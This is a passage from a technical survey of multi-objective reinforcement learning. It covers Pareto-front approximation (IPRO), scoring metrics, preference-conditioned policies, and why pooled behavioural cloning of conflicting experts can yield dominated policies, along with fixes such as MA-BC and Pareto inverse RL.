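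Step 3 can use the Tchebycheff rule, measured from the reference point, or maximize the sum of the objectives while requiring each to exceed the reference point by at least τ. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO reaches an approximate front for any class of policies if step 3 is exact. Step 3 is not exact with neural networks, because training may fail to find a policy that exists. IPRO corrects such a failure only if a later result contradicts it.

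IPRO was tested on three tasks with three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel, and some of the undominated policies are not optimal for any weights. Minecart is a mining task with three objectives, designed so that weighted sums work well. In Reacher, a robot arm has to stay close to four balls. The table gives the largest distance from any return on the front to the nearest return found, averaged over five training runs.

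| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weighted sums) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning (weighted sums) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

As expected, the methods based on weighted sums do badly on the first task and best on the second. IPRO with A2C is at or near the top on all three, but it usually needs more training data because it learns one policy at a time. The true fronts were unknown and were approximated by the best policies that any of the methods had found, so the real errors may be larger.

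### How hard is the problem?

The number of undominated policies can be very large even when the front has a simple shape. The earlier example with 20 successive choices between Up and Down has more than a million undominated deterministic policies. But if the agent may randomize, the front is a single line segment, and the two policies at its ends are enough to describe it.

For deterministic policies, finding even one with a required trade-off can be hard. Suppose an agent makes a series of choices without discounting, and choice i gives a reward of aᵢ, a whole number, on whichever of two objectives the agent chooses. A deterministic policy that earns at least half of the total on each objective exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, and no efficient general method is known. An agent that may toss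 a fair coin at every choice gets half of the total on each objective on average, without any search. Röpke and colleagues cite more general results. Finding the best deterministic policy under minimum requirements is NP-complete if its actions depend only on the current state, and finding an undominated one above a reference point is NP-hard if it may use memory. They add that mixed-integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices, often works in practice.

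Approximation makes the number of policies manageable. In the Up and Down example, 50 well-spaced policies come within about 1% of the range of every undominated return. IPRO has a general bound on the number of searches. If kⱼ is the range of objective j divided by the tolerance τ, rounded up, it needs at most

k₁k₂…k_d − (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)…(k_d − 1)

of them. At a tolerance of 10% of each range, that is 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five. At 1%, it is 199 for two and 29,701 for three. The cost therefore grows modestly with precision but exponentially with the number of objectives. If the process is known and the agent may randomize, each search takes polynomial time, so the whole approximation does too for a fixed number of objectives. For deterministic policies the number of searches is the same, but each one may be hard.

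### Scoring a whole set

To compare two approximate fronts, researchers usually reduce each to a single number. **Hypervolume** is the volume of the region that the set dominates, down to a fixed reference point. Adding an undominated policy always increases it, as long as the policy is better than the reference point on every objective. Expected utility is the average satisfaction of users who each choose their favourite policy from the set K:

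EU(K) = E[ max u(J(π)) over π in K ],

where the expectation is over a distribution of utility functions u, often weighted sums with random weights.

The two scores can disagree, as they do for the sets {A, B} and {C} in the three-action example with c = 0.6, when the reference point is (0, 0) and the weights are drawn uniformly.

| Set | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.75 |
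| {C} | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.36 | 0.76 |

{C} has a higher hypervolume than {A, B}, because A and B each score zero on one objective and so cover no area. {A, B} has the higher expected utility, because most users care mainly about one objective. Adding C to {A, B} raises the hypervolume from 0 to 0.36 but the expected utility by only 0.01. The hypervolume ranking also depends on the reference point. It reverses at (−1, −1), where {A, B} scores 3 and {C} scores 2.56.

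Expected utility is closer to what users want, provided that the assumed distribution resembles the real one. But because it is an average, it can be high even when a minority of users are served badly. Röpke and colleagues therefore also report the maximum utility loss, which is the most that any user in a sample loses by choosing from the set instead of the full front. If every user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the maximum loss is 0.1 for {A, B}, which occurs at equal weights, and 0.4 for {C}, which occurs when only one objective counts.

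A fourth score, sparsity, averages the squared gaps between neighbouring points, and lower values are better. It is useful only alongside the other scores, because a set with a single policy has a sparsity of 0 even if that policy is bad.

### One network for all weights

Training a separate neural network for each trade-off takes a lot of computation. A preference-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the user's weights on the objectives as an input along with the state. These weights vary at random during training, so experience with one trade-off improves the network for similar ones. Afterwards, users can change their weights without retraining the network.

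Weighted sums are awkward for such a network because a tiny change in the weights can switch the best policy to a completely different one. In the three-action example with c below 1/2, the best choice jumps from B to A as the weight on the first objective passes 1/2. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* uses the smooth Tchebycheff rule instead. It proves that, if the agent may randomize, each positive weight vector has exactly one best return. That return is undominated, and it changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero. Every undominated return is also best for some weights.

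With the reference point at (1, 1) and smoothing parameter μ, the best mixture in this example plays A with probability

p = w + μ ln( w / (1 − w) ),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. At μ = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the share of A from 50% to 64%.

In each round, the training algorithm computes how fast the smooth score would rise with each objective at the current return, and uses these rates as weights to combine the objectives into a single reward. It then improves the policy for that reward, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. After k rounds, the gap to the best score is at most proportional to 1/k. The proof covers problems small enough for the algorithm to store a separate entry for every state and action, but not neural networks.

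On eight tasks with discrete actions from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems, the neural version had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, compared with 3.75 for the best method from other researchers. On expected utility it led by only 3.12 to 3.38, well within the margin of error. According to the theory, the method covers the front densely, which improves hypervolume more than expected utility when users' utility functions are weighted sums. On eight simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, a simplified version that learned without a model of its environment tied for first on hypervolume and came a close second on expected utility.

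*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains such policies entirely from recorded behaviour, using D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recorded runs of simulated robots with two or three objectives. Its network turns random noise into short sequences of states and actions, guided by the user's weights or a short text such as "run economically". Training uses all the available runs first, then only the undominated runs and those that would become undominated if those were removed.

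To test whether the network could handle unfamiliar trade-offs, it was trained with 30% of the data removed, so that some ranges of weights were missing. On recordings of expert behaviour, it had a higher hypervolume than the previous best method, MODULI, in 11 of 12 settings. Over 36 comparisons, the median improvement was only 0.98% in hypervolume but 29% in sparsity. The network spreads its policies more evenly along the front but hardly moves the front outwards, perhaps because it can only learn from what the recorded robots did.

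A user may also start with policies that each specialize in one objective. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, fill in the trade-offs between these specialists by training only on the specialists' stored experience. Their method finds a large gap between known returns and sets the weights in proportion to the return at the gap's centre. It then trains a new policy to imitate stored actions, giving more influence to those that look better under these weights. These weights can differ from the ones that optimistic linear support would choose. At c = 0.6, the gap between A and C is centred at (0.8, 0.3), which gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. An exact solver would return A for these weights, so any compromise between A and C has to come from the imitation step.

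The method matched established ones on five simulated robot tasks with far less new data, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much less. According to the introduction, other methods use up to 1,000 times as many samples. According to the abstract, the method uses 0.001% as many samples as they do, which is a factor of 100,000.

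## Why can imitating several good experts produce a dominated policy?

The methods described so far all need rewards. Imitation learning needs only demonstrations, which are recordings of what an expert did in each situation. Its oldest form, behavioural cloning, treats imitation as supervised learning and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

maximize Σ log π(a | s), summed over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a.

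If the policy has separate probabilities for each state, the solution matches the recorded action frequencies in that state. For example, if the driver braked in 70 out of 100 recordings of a wet bend, the clone brakes there with probability 0.7.

With one expert, the recorded action frequencies approach the expert's probabilities in every state the expert visits as the data grow, so the clone's return approaches the expert's. If the expert is undominated, the clone's return therefore approaches the Pareto front. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues cite a standard guarantee that |S|/((1 − γ)²ε) recorded state-action pairs are enough to get within ε of a deterministic expert's return, where |S| is the number of states. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, that is 20,000 pairs.

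Several undominated experts give no such target, because each is right for a different trade-off and the recordings don't show which trade-off the learner should adopt. Pooled cloning merges all the recordings anyway and trains one policy on them, which Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe as common practice in robotics and in the training of language models. The resulting compromise depends on how many recordings each expert supplied, which is unrelated to what any user wants.

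### Two good experts and a bad clone

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that pooled cloning can fail even with unlimited data. Their proof uses the three-action example with c = 5/6. One expert always plays A, the other always plays B, and neither is dominated. If each supplies half the recordings, the clone plays A and B with probability 1/2 each.

| Policy | Return per step | Return at γ = 0.9 |
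|---|---|---|
| Expert A | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Expert B | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Pooled clone | (1/2, 1/2) | (5, 5) |
| Always C | (5/6, 5/6) | (8.33, 8.33) |

C beats the clone on both objectives by (5/6 − 1/2)/(1 − γ) = 1/(3(1 − γ)), or 3.33 at γ = 0.9. More data cannot help, because neither expert ever plays C. The gap grows with c and approaches half the range of returns as c approaches 1.

Changing the share of recordings from each expert doesn't solve the problem. If 90% of the recordings come from expert A, the clone earns (9, 1). C no longer dominates it, but a policy that plays A 88% of the time and C 12% of the time does, earning (9.8, 1). Adding an expert who plays C helps only partly. With a third of the recordings from each of the three experts, the clone earns (6.11, 6.11), and the expert who plays C still dominates it.

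### When is the pooled clone undominated?

The proof shows that pooling can fail. A general condition for when it fails follows from standard facts about occupancy measures, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also sets out. Suppose that expert ℓ supplies a positive share αₗ of the recordings, that each expert's recorded pairs follow its occupancy measure dₗ, and that the data is unlimited.

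1. The pair (s, a) makes up a share d̄(s, a) = Σ αₗdₗ(s, a) of the pooled recordings. The clone copies frequencies, so it plays a in state s with probability d̄(s, a) / Σₐ′ d̄(s, a′).
2. Each dₗ satisfies the balance equations. These are linear, so d̄ satisfies them too. The formula in step 1 is the rule that recovers a policy from its occupancy measure, so d̄ is the clone's occupancy measure.
3. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the clone's return is the weighted average of the experts' returns: J(clone) = Σ αₗJ(πₗ).
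4. For any weight vector w, the clone's score is therefore the average of the experts' scores. It equals the best achievable score only if every expert achieves that score.
5. An achievable return is undominated exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. The pooled clone is therefore undominated exactly when one strictly positive weight vector makes all the experts optimal.

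This common-weights condition doesn't depend on the shares αₗ. In the three-action example, both experts are optimal for equal weights when c is at most 1/2, but no weights make both optimal when c is above 1/2. In that case, A and C are both optimal for the weights (c, 1 − c), so pooling an expert who plays A with one who plays C doesn't produce a dominated policy.

With more than two experts, the pooled clone can be dominated even if each pair of experts is optimal under some shared weights. Suppose three experts earn (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a fourth policy earns (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) make the first two experts optimal, with a score of 0.45 against 0.4 for the fourth policy, and similar weights work for the other pairs. But no weights make all three experts optimal, because they tie only under equal weights, where each scores 1/3 and the fourth policy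 scores 0.4. The pooled clone of all three earns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the fourth policy dominates it.

The linear program for testing domination also gives the size of the loss. The largest margin by which some policy beats the clone on every objective at once is

min over w of Σ αₗ [ best score under w − score of expert ℓ under w ],

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In other words, it is the experts' average shortfall under the weights that suit them best as a group. At c = 5/6, equal weights give each expert a score of 1/2 and C a score of 5/6, so the margin is 1/3 per step.

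Disagreement between experts is harmless when they share a weight vector under which all their policies are optimal. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why recordings may show different actions in the same situation, including personal style, equally good choices and factors that the recording leaves out. Two drivers who take equally good routes share a weight vector, so a clone that picks between the routes at random loses nothing. But drivers who put very different weights on speed and safety usually don't share one, unless no policy offers a better compromise than alternating between them.

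Real recordings usually cover whole runs and give late steps the same weight as early ones, so they don't follow the discounted occupancy measure exactly. For tasks that end, the same derivation works with undiscounted returns, with each expert weighted in proportion to its number of runs.

### Two other ways to average experts

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues explain their theorem by noting that averaging two undominated policies' action probabilities in each state can produce a dominated policy. With a single state, this average is the same as the pooled clone. With several states, the two generally differ because pooled cloning gives each expert more influence in the states it visits more often.

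The car in the earlier example starts on a motorway and can leave it for good to drive in a town. Staying on the motorway earns (1, 0) per step. Leaving earns (0, 1), as does each later step of driving fast in town, while driving slowly there earns nothing. One expert always stays on the motorway but would drive slowly if it were in town. The other leaves at once and drives fast in town. With γ = 0.9 and returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the experts earn (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, and both are optimal when the objectives have equal weights.

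The pooled clone stays on the motorway with probability 10/11 at each step and always drives fast in town, because the expert who stays on the motorway recorded no data in town. It earns (0.5, 0.5), which is undominated. Averaging the experts' action probabilities instead gives a car that stays with probability 1/2 and drives fast in town with probability 1/2. This car earns (0.09, 0.5), so the pooled clone dominates it. Imitation could produce this average if both experts labelled the same situations, including ones they would never get into themselves.

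So averaging action probabilities can fail even when the experts share a weight vector. Li and colleagues prove that averaging is safe if both experts' actions are optimal for the same weights in every state, including states that only one of them visits. The averaged policy's returns can also lie above the line between the experts' returns. If slow driving in town earned (0.9, 0.9), the averaged policy would earn (0.46, 0.87), although leaving the motorway and always driving slowly would still dominate it.

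A policy that outputs a single number, such as a steering angle, may average the experts' actions. Datres and colleagues note that standard regression predicts the mean of the recorded actions, which may be an action that no expert would take. If one cyclist passes a tree on the left and another on the right, averaging their steering angles leads into the tree. But the mean can also be a good compromise. Suppose speed v, between 0 and 1, earns rewards of (v, 1 − v²) on two objectives. Experts who choose v = 1 and v = 0 earn (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean speed earns (0.5, 0.75), which is undominated and better than the average of (0.5, 0.5) from choosing between the two speeds with equal probability.

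### Experiments with pooled data

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested pooled cloning on three grid worlds, recording two experts in each. Each expert maximized a single objective and started from positions drawn at random from the whole grid.

| Task | Experts | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | time, treasure | the more valuable treasures are farther away |
| Resource Gathering | gold, gems | two resources, with enemies as a third objective |
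| Slippery Y-Maze | gold, gem | gold at the end of one branch, a gem at the end of the other |

Each learned policy's distance from the Pareto front was averaged over 100 trials. The distance was computed as the margin from the linear program that tests for domination, with each objective divided by its range on the front, so a positive value proves that the policy is dominated.

In all three tasks, the clone trained on the experts' pooled recordings remained short of the Pareto front, however much data it had. Clones trained on a single expert did converge to the front, so the recordings were good enough.

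In Deep Sea Treasure, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also compared the pooled clone with the closest policy on the front. The clone randomized in every state where the experts disagreed, while the closest undominated policy randomized in only one, where it chose between two neighbouring treasures. They conclude that the clone randomizes in too many states. But a policy can randomize in every state and remain undominated if the actions it mixes are optimal for the same weights. The clone's actions don't meet this condition, because the time expert heads for a nearby treasure and the treasure expert for the most valuable one. The treasures in between offer better compromises than alternating between those extremes.

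### What goes wrong in the maze?

The Slippery Y-Maze has a stem of 20 cells and two branches of 10 cells each. Every action in the stem carries a 10% risk of falling off, which ends the run with no reward, but the branches are safe. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say the experts' actions differ only at the fork, where one turns towards the gold and the other towards the gem. They argue that these conflicting actions make the clone dither at the fork, so it keeps running the 10% risk.

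The common-weights condition contradicts this explanation. If the experts disagreed only at the fork, both would be optimal for equal weights because the maze is symmetric. The clone would turn left or right at random, leave the stem after that one action, and walk to the end of the branch, so its return would be undominated.

But runs can also start inside the branches. An expert who wants only gold and starts in the gem branch turns back and crosses the fork, with a 90% chance of getting the gold. With weight w on gold, turning back is optimal only if 0.9w ≥ 1 − w, or w ≥ 0.53. Similarly, the gem expert turns back from the gold branch, which is optimal only if w ≤ 0.47. The clone copies both experts, and no weight satisfies both conditions, so the clone is dominated.

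If we ignore the very slight discounting (γ = 0.9999), a clone trained on unlimited data averages (0.336, 0.336), because each expert collects its own target in 67.3% of runs. A policy that walks outwards in both branches and tosses a coin at the fork averages (0.349, 0.349). The clone's loss on each objective is only about 2% of what either expert earns on its own objective.

The clone is dominated because it has learned from experts who cross a dangerous fork to avoid a prize that they don't value. Its walking back and forth in the branches is not the cause either. Its occupancy measure is the average of the experts' measures, so it spends as much time in the stem as they do on average and falls off no more often.

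### Can a more expressive model follow one expert at a time?

One objection is that modern models need not blend the experts. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) train robots with a model that gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block that it can approach from the left or the right. They report that the policy learns both approaches and "commits to only one mode within each rollout". A model that behaved like this with conflicting experts would follow one of them throughout each run, so every run would be sound.

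However, a model that picks an expert at the start of each run, in proportion to each expert's share of the recordings, earns the same weighted average of the experts' returns as the pooled clone. At c = 5/6 and γ = 0.9, half of its runs earn (10, 0) and half earn (0, 10), so its average is (5, 5), and C still dominates it.

C no longer dominates the model that commits to one expert if we compare whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages. C earns (8.33, 8.33) in every run, while that model earns (10, 0) or (0, 10), so C is never better on both objectives. Against a clone that tosses a coin at every step, C does better on both objectives in more than 99% of runs.

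Whether commitment is worthwhile therefore depends on who bears the outcomes. The operator of a delivery fleet would do better if every van used the compromise, but a passenger on a single trip may prefer either expert to it. For example, if the passenger's utility for a per-step return (x, y) is x⁴ + y⁴, A and B each give 1, while C gives 0.96.

Committing to one expert can also be difficult. In the block-pushing task, a robot that has started to move left can observe its position, and the recordings from there continue to the left. In the three-action example, the state never changes, so a model whose only input is the current state has no information about which expert it has been following. It needs memory or a label identifying the expert to imitate.

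Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, tested two models designed for recordings with several kinds of behaviour: a diffusion model and the Behavior Transformer. They mixed recordings from two experts with different priorities, varying the proportions, and trained a separate policy on each mixture. The table compares the hypervolume of the resulting sets of policies with that of policies trained on the true rewards. A higher hypervolume is better.

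| Task | True rewards | Diffusion model | Behavior Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.06 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Swimmer | 5.60 | 3.56 | 3.86 |
| Cheetah | 5.09 | 3.97 | 2.22 |
| Ant | 6.30 | 3.73 | 1.90 |
| Ant, two directions | 6.78 | 3.76 | 1.54 |

The diffusion model's hypervolume is 22% to 45% lower than that of the policies trained on rewards. Averaging alone could cause a loss of this size. If the true front were a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), perfect imitation of every mixture would reach only the straight line between the ends, which has 36% less area under it. The results don't separate the effect of averaging from ordinary imitation errors, which probably explain some of the Behavior Transformer's much larger losses.

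Success on standard robot tasks is weak evidence that expressive models keep different experts' behaviors separate. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled many actions from such models in situations where several actions should be equally good, and found that the samples did not form distinct groups. Replacing the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered the score only from 0.97 to 0.95 on the block-pushing task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task.

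A model may also imitate different experts in different states. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues trained diffusion models on an artificial task with four valid groups of actions in every situation. With 1,000 recordings, each from a different situation, the model memorized the one action it had seen in each. When the same number of recordings covered only 10 situations, with 100 actions in each, the model reproduced all four groups evenly. With 100,000 recordings, one action per situation was enough for it to do so.

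When experts conflict and data is scarce, such memorization could produce a patchwork policy that copies one expert in one state and the other in the next. In the earlier example where half of the trips start on a motorway and half in a town, driving fast everywhere averages (1.5, 0), driving slowly everywhere averages (0, 1.5), and the pooled clone averages (0.75, 0.75). A patchwork could be the best compromise, averaging (1, 1), or the worst, averaging (0.5, 0.5), depending on which expert's action the model memorized in each place.

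Alternatively, the model may follow the same expert in nearly every run. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, and paired every demonstration with its mirror image so that both directions were equally common. Each policy still favored one direction, choosing it in 97.6% of runs on average. The favored direction varied with the random seed used in training.

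The two directions are equally good in that task, so there is no conflict between objectives. But if a model favoured expert A this strongly in the three-action example at c = 5/6, its average return would be almost undominated. Another policy could beat it on both objectives by about 0.016 per step, compared with 0.33 for an even mixture. However, chance would decide which expert's priorities the model adopted. Zhang and colleagues reduce the collapse by matching each action sequence with similar noise during training, which made the rarer behaviour 6 to 14.6 times more common in three simulated tasks. With conflicting experts, restoring the balance this way would move the average return back towards the dominated midpoint.

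## How can a learner use conflicting demonstrations and stay undominated?

The simplest way to avoid the dominated compromise that pooled cloning produces is to train a separate clone on each expert's recordings. But each expert must then supply enough recordings to cover all the states they visit, even if the experts agree almost everywhere. For example, ten drivers with different views on speed all stop at red lights, but each driver's clone must learn to stop from that driver's recordings alone.

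### Sharing data where the experts agree

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues propose an algorithm that separates the recordings only where it has to. They call it MA-BC, for multi-output augmented behavioural cloning, and it has three steps:

1. Mark a state as disputed if the recordings show two experts choosing different actions there.
2. Put all recordings from the other states into a shared pool, whoever made them.
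3. For each expert, train one clone on that expert's own recordings plus the shared pool.

In the three-action example, experts A and B disagree in the only state, so one clone always plays A and the other always plays B. Neither clone is dominated, but neither ever plays C, even when C would be an excellent compromise.

The path theorem inspired the method but doesn't guarantee that experts agree in many states, so the benefit of sharing varies by problem.

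### How much data does sharing save?

Suppose the experts are deterministic and truly disagree in K of the |S| states. Expert ℓ supplies Nₗ of the N recorded state-action pairs, drawn independently from that expert's occupancy measure. The expected return of clone ℓ is then within

εₗ = κₗ(|S| − K) / (e(1 − γ)²N) + K / (e(1 − γ)²Nₗ)

of the expert's return on every objective, where e ≈ 2.718. The first term covers the agreed states, where everyone's recordings help. The second covers the disputed states, where only the expert's own recordings are reliable. The coefficient κₗ measures how well the pooled data cover the agreed states that expert ℓ visits.

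The proof bounds the time the expert spends in states that are missing from the data. If an expert spends a share d of the time in some state, N samples all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᴺ. The expected share of time that the expert spends there without the clone having seen it is d(1 − d)ᴺ, which is never more than 1/(eN) and is largest for a state that turns up about once in N samples. Adding this up over the states gives the numerators in the bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) converts shares of time into numbers of steps, and the other limits how much return a single wrong action can lose.

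For separate clones, the same argument gives |S| / (e(1 − γ)²Nₗ). Suppose there are ten experts, 1,000 states, 10 disputed states, γ = 0.9, κ = 1 for every expert and a permitted error of 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | Samples from each expert | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clones | 368,000 | 3.68 million |
| MA-BC, unequal contributions allowed | at least 7,400 | 736,000 |
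| MA-BC, equal contributions | 40,100 | 401,000 |

The second row comes from a corollary that allots half of the error to each of the two terms. It shows that an expert can contribute very little if the others contribute enough. The third row comes from putting equal contributions directly into the bound, which gives a lower total. Real recordings would need to be longer, because successive steps of one run are not independent samples.

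The guarantee is also stronger than the definition of an ε-approximate Pareto front policy requires, because the clone's return approaches that of an undominated expert and so cannot converge to a dominated return.

### When does sharing bring nothing?

The coefficient κₗ is the largest ratio, over all agreed states, of expert ℓ's share of time in a state to that state's share of the pooled data. If all experts visit the agreed states equally often, κₗ is 1. Suppose two experts contribute equal amounts of data, and the second spends half as much time as the first in some agreed state. The first expert's ratio for that state is then 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 4/3. If the second expert never visits the state, the ratio is 2. In general, κₗ can be as high as N/Nₗ, and the bound is then the same as for separate clones.

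One such state pushes κₗ to its maximum, because the coefficient is a worst case. The algorithm may still save a lot of data in the other states. The proof would also work with the sum of the ratios over all agreed states, which a single bad state hardly changes.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm that returns one policy per expert, there is a problem on which its error is at least a constant times the two terms above, up to a ceiling set by the largest possible loss. In their construction, each of two experts enters either a shared block of states or a private one. Each state has two actions. The correct one earns a reward and moves the agent to a random state in the same block, while the wrong one ends all rewards. In a state missing from the data, the learner can only guess. Because each correct action leads to another random state, the agent risks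 a wrong guess at every step, which makes both factors of 1/(1 − γ) unavoidable.

The lower bound requires each policy to correspond to a particular expert. Otherwise, a learner could clone the best-documented expert and return ten copies of that policy, all undominated but useless to anyone with other priorities.

Noise in the recordings also reduces sharing. If one driver brakes by mistake where another accelerates, the algorithm permanently marks the state as disputed. Two experts who randomize in the same way will also seem to disagree when their recorded actions differ. The clones remain sound in the second case, but the algorithm gains less from having several experts.

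### Experiments with labelled experts

MA-BC needed less data than separate clones to approach the Pareto front in all three grid worlds where pooled cloning had failed. In the Slippery Y-Maze, the experts agree in only 19 of the 40 cells, because each turns back in the branch that leads to the other's prize, but that was enough agreement to reduce the data needed.

MA-BC's advantage over separate clones depended on how much the experts' routes overlapped. In Resource Gathering and Deep Sea Treasure, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues varied the probability that a run began in a random cell instead of a fixed one. When random starts were more common, the experts visited more of the same cells and MA-BC's advantage grew.

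With very little data, the algorithm can wrongly share actions between experts. In Deep Sea Treasure, with five runs from each expert, the clone of the time expert used the treasure expert's actions in four states where they led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 runs from each, the conflict appeared in the data for three of those states, and the clone copied its own expert there. A shared action can be wrong only in states that the cloned expert has not yet visited in the data, so these errors disappear as the data grow.

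### What if nobody knows which expert made each recording?

Recordings often come without names. If each run comes from a single expert, the runs themselves can show which disputed actions belong together. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues build a graph from them:

1. Mark every state in which the recordings contain more than one action.
2. Make a node for each recorded action in each marked state.
3. Connect two nodes if the same run contains both.
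4. Treat each connected group of nodes as one expert, and train a clone on that group plus the recordings from the unmarked states.

The method assumes that no two experts choose the same action in any disputed state. This always holds with two experts but can fail with three or more. If two of three drivers brake at a bend and the third doesn't, the shared "brake" node joins the two drivers' groups, and the learner pools conflicting experts again. The assumption is demanding because it allows at most four experts when there are four actions. Without it, the learner would have to search for the largest sets of mutually compatible runs, which is NP-hard.

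The error bound gains a term for the chance that the graph is disconnected. Suppose K disputed states form a chain, and each sample links any given pair of neighbours with probability at least p. The chance that some link is missing after N samples is then at most (K − 1)(1 − p)ᴺ. For 10 disputed states, p = 0.001 and N = 10,000, this is about 0.04%. The calculation treats links as independent, although in practice a long run creates many links at once.

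No amount of data helps if runs never link the disputed states. In the earlier example of trips that start on a motorway or in a town and end after one choice, the graph is four isolated nodes. The recordings could have come from one driver who is always fast and another who is always slow. They could equally well have come from two drivers who are each fast in only one place, one of whom is dominated.

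Mistakes also do more harm without labels. When the experts are known, a mistake only stops the sharing in one state. Without labels, a single run in which one expert mistakenly takes the other's action can join their groups in the graph and return the learner to pooled cloning.

### Continuous states and a drone

A flying drone almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so the recordings would contain no directly comparable states. The continuous version of MA-BC therefore compares nearby ones. It lets a clone borrow a recorded pair (s′, a′) from another expert if its own expert has a pair (s, a) with

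‖s − s′‖ ≤ δ and ‖a − a′‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where L limits how quickly the expert's action can change from one state to another. Suppose L = 2 and two actions differ by 0.15. If their states are 0.05 apart, the rule allows a difference of only 0.1 and rejects the pair. If they are 0.1 apart, it allows 0.2 and accepts the pair, provided that δ is at least 0.1. A larger δ therefore gives the clone more data but also more actions that its own expert would not have taken.

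Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and four controls. One expert followed its course closely and the other saved energy. When data were scarce, a large δ greatly improved the clone of the energy-saving expert. With plenty of data, a small δ gave the lowest error, and the best δ was smaller at N = 100 than at N = 40.

This version has no guarantee. Exact conflicts almost never occur, so new data do not remove a wrongly borrowed action the way they do in a grid. The test also made the task easier by taking L from the experts' true control rules, which a learner would normally have to estimate.

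### Generating compromises that nobody demonstrated

MA-BC gives users a choice of existing experts. Kim and colleagues try to fill in the trade-offs between two experts with Pareto inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, and a policy can then learn from that reward. Their method works in three stages:

1. Infer a reward function and train a policy for each expert separately.
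2. Infer a new reward function that is close to one of the previous two and correspondingly farther from the other, and train a policy on it. Do the same near the other one, then repeat the step to move further into the gap.
3. Train a single diffusion model on the behaviour of all the policies, with the desired trade-off as an input.

The distance between reward functions ignores certain differences that leave the best policy unchanged. When Kim and colleagues used the mean squared difference instead, hypervolume fell from 4.97 to 3.37 on the Cheetah task and from 5.37 to 2.28 on the two-direction Ant task.

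The table compares the method with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on mixtures of the two experts' recordings. All numbers are hypervolumes.

| Task | True rewards | Mixed recordings | Pareto method, stages 1 and 2 | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6.06 | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Swimmer | 5.60 | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 |
| Cheetah | 5.09 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 |
| Ant | 6.30 | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 |
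| Ant, two directions | 6.78 | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 |
| Car, three objectives | 2.89 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 |

The full method beats mixing on every task. With three objectives, all of the gain comes from the diffusion model, probably because it can produce policies for many more trade-offs than the earlier stages did. On Cheetah, the method also beats the policies trained on true rewards, so those policies cannot have reached the true Pareto front.

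In a driving simulator, Kim and colleagues started from a comfortable style that never changed lanes and a sporty one that overtook often. The generated policies ranged between the two styles, and a balanced one changed lanes once.

Unlike MA-BC, this method has to try out its policies in the environment or a simulator. It also has no guarantee of finding undominated policies. Kim and colleagues bound each policy's loss by the distances between reward functions, but their derivation treats the inferred rewards as the true objectives. In the three-action example with c = 5/6, C is clearly best halfway between the experts' true rewards. But neither expert plays C, so a learner might infer that C is worth 0 to both. Halfway between those inferred rewards, A and B tie for best and C is worst. The method can find a good compromise only if its inferred rewards are roughly right about behaviour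 that no expert demonstrated.

### Logged data with rewards

If the demonstrations include the reward vectors, the learner can evaluate actions as well as copy them. Rewards matter most when the demonstrators' policies are dominated, since MA-BC would reproduce their faults.

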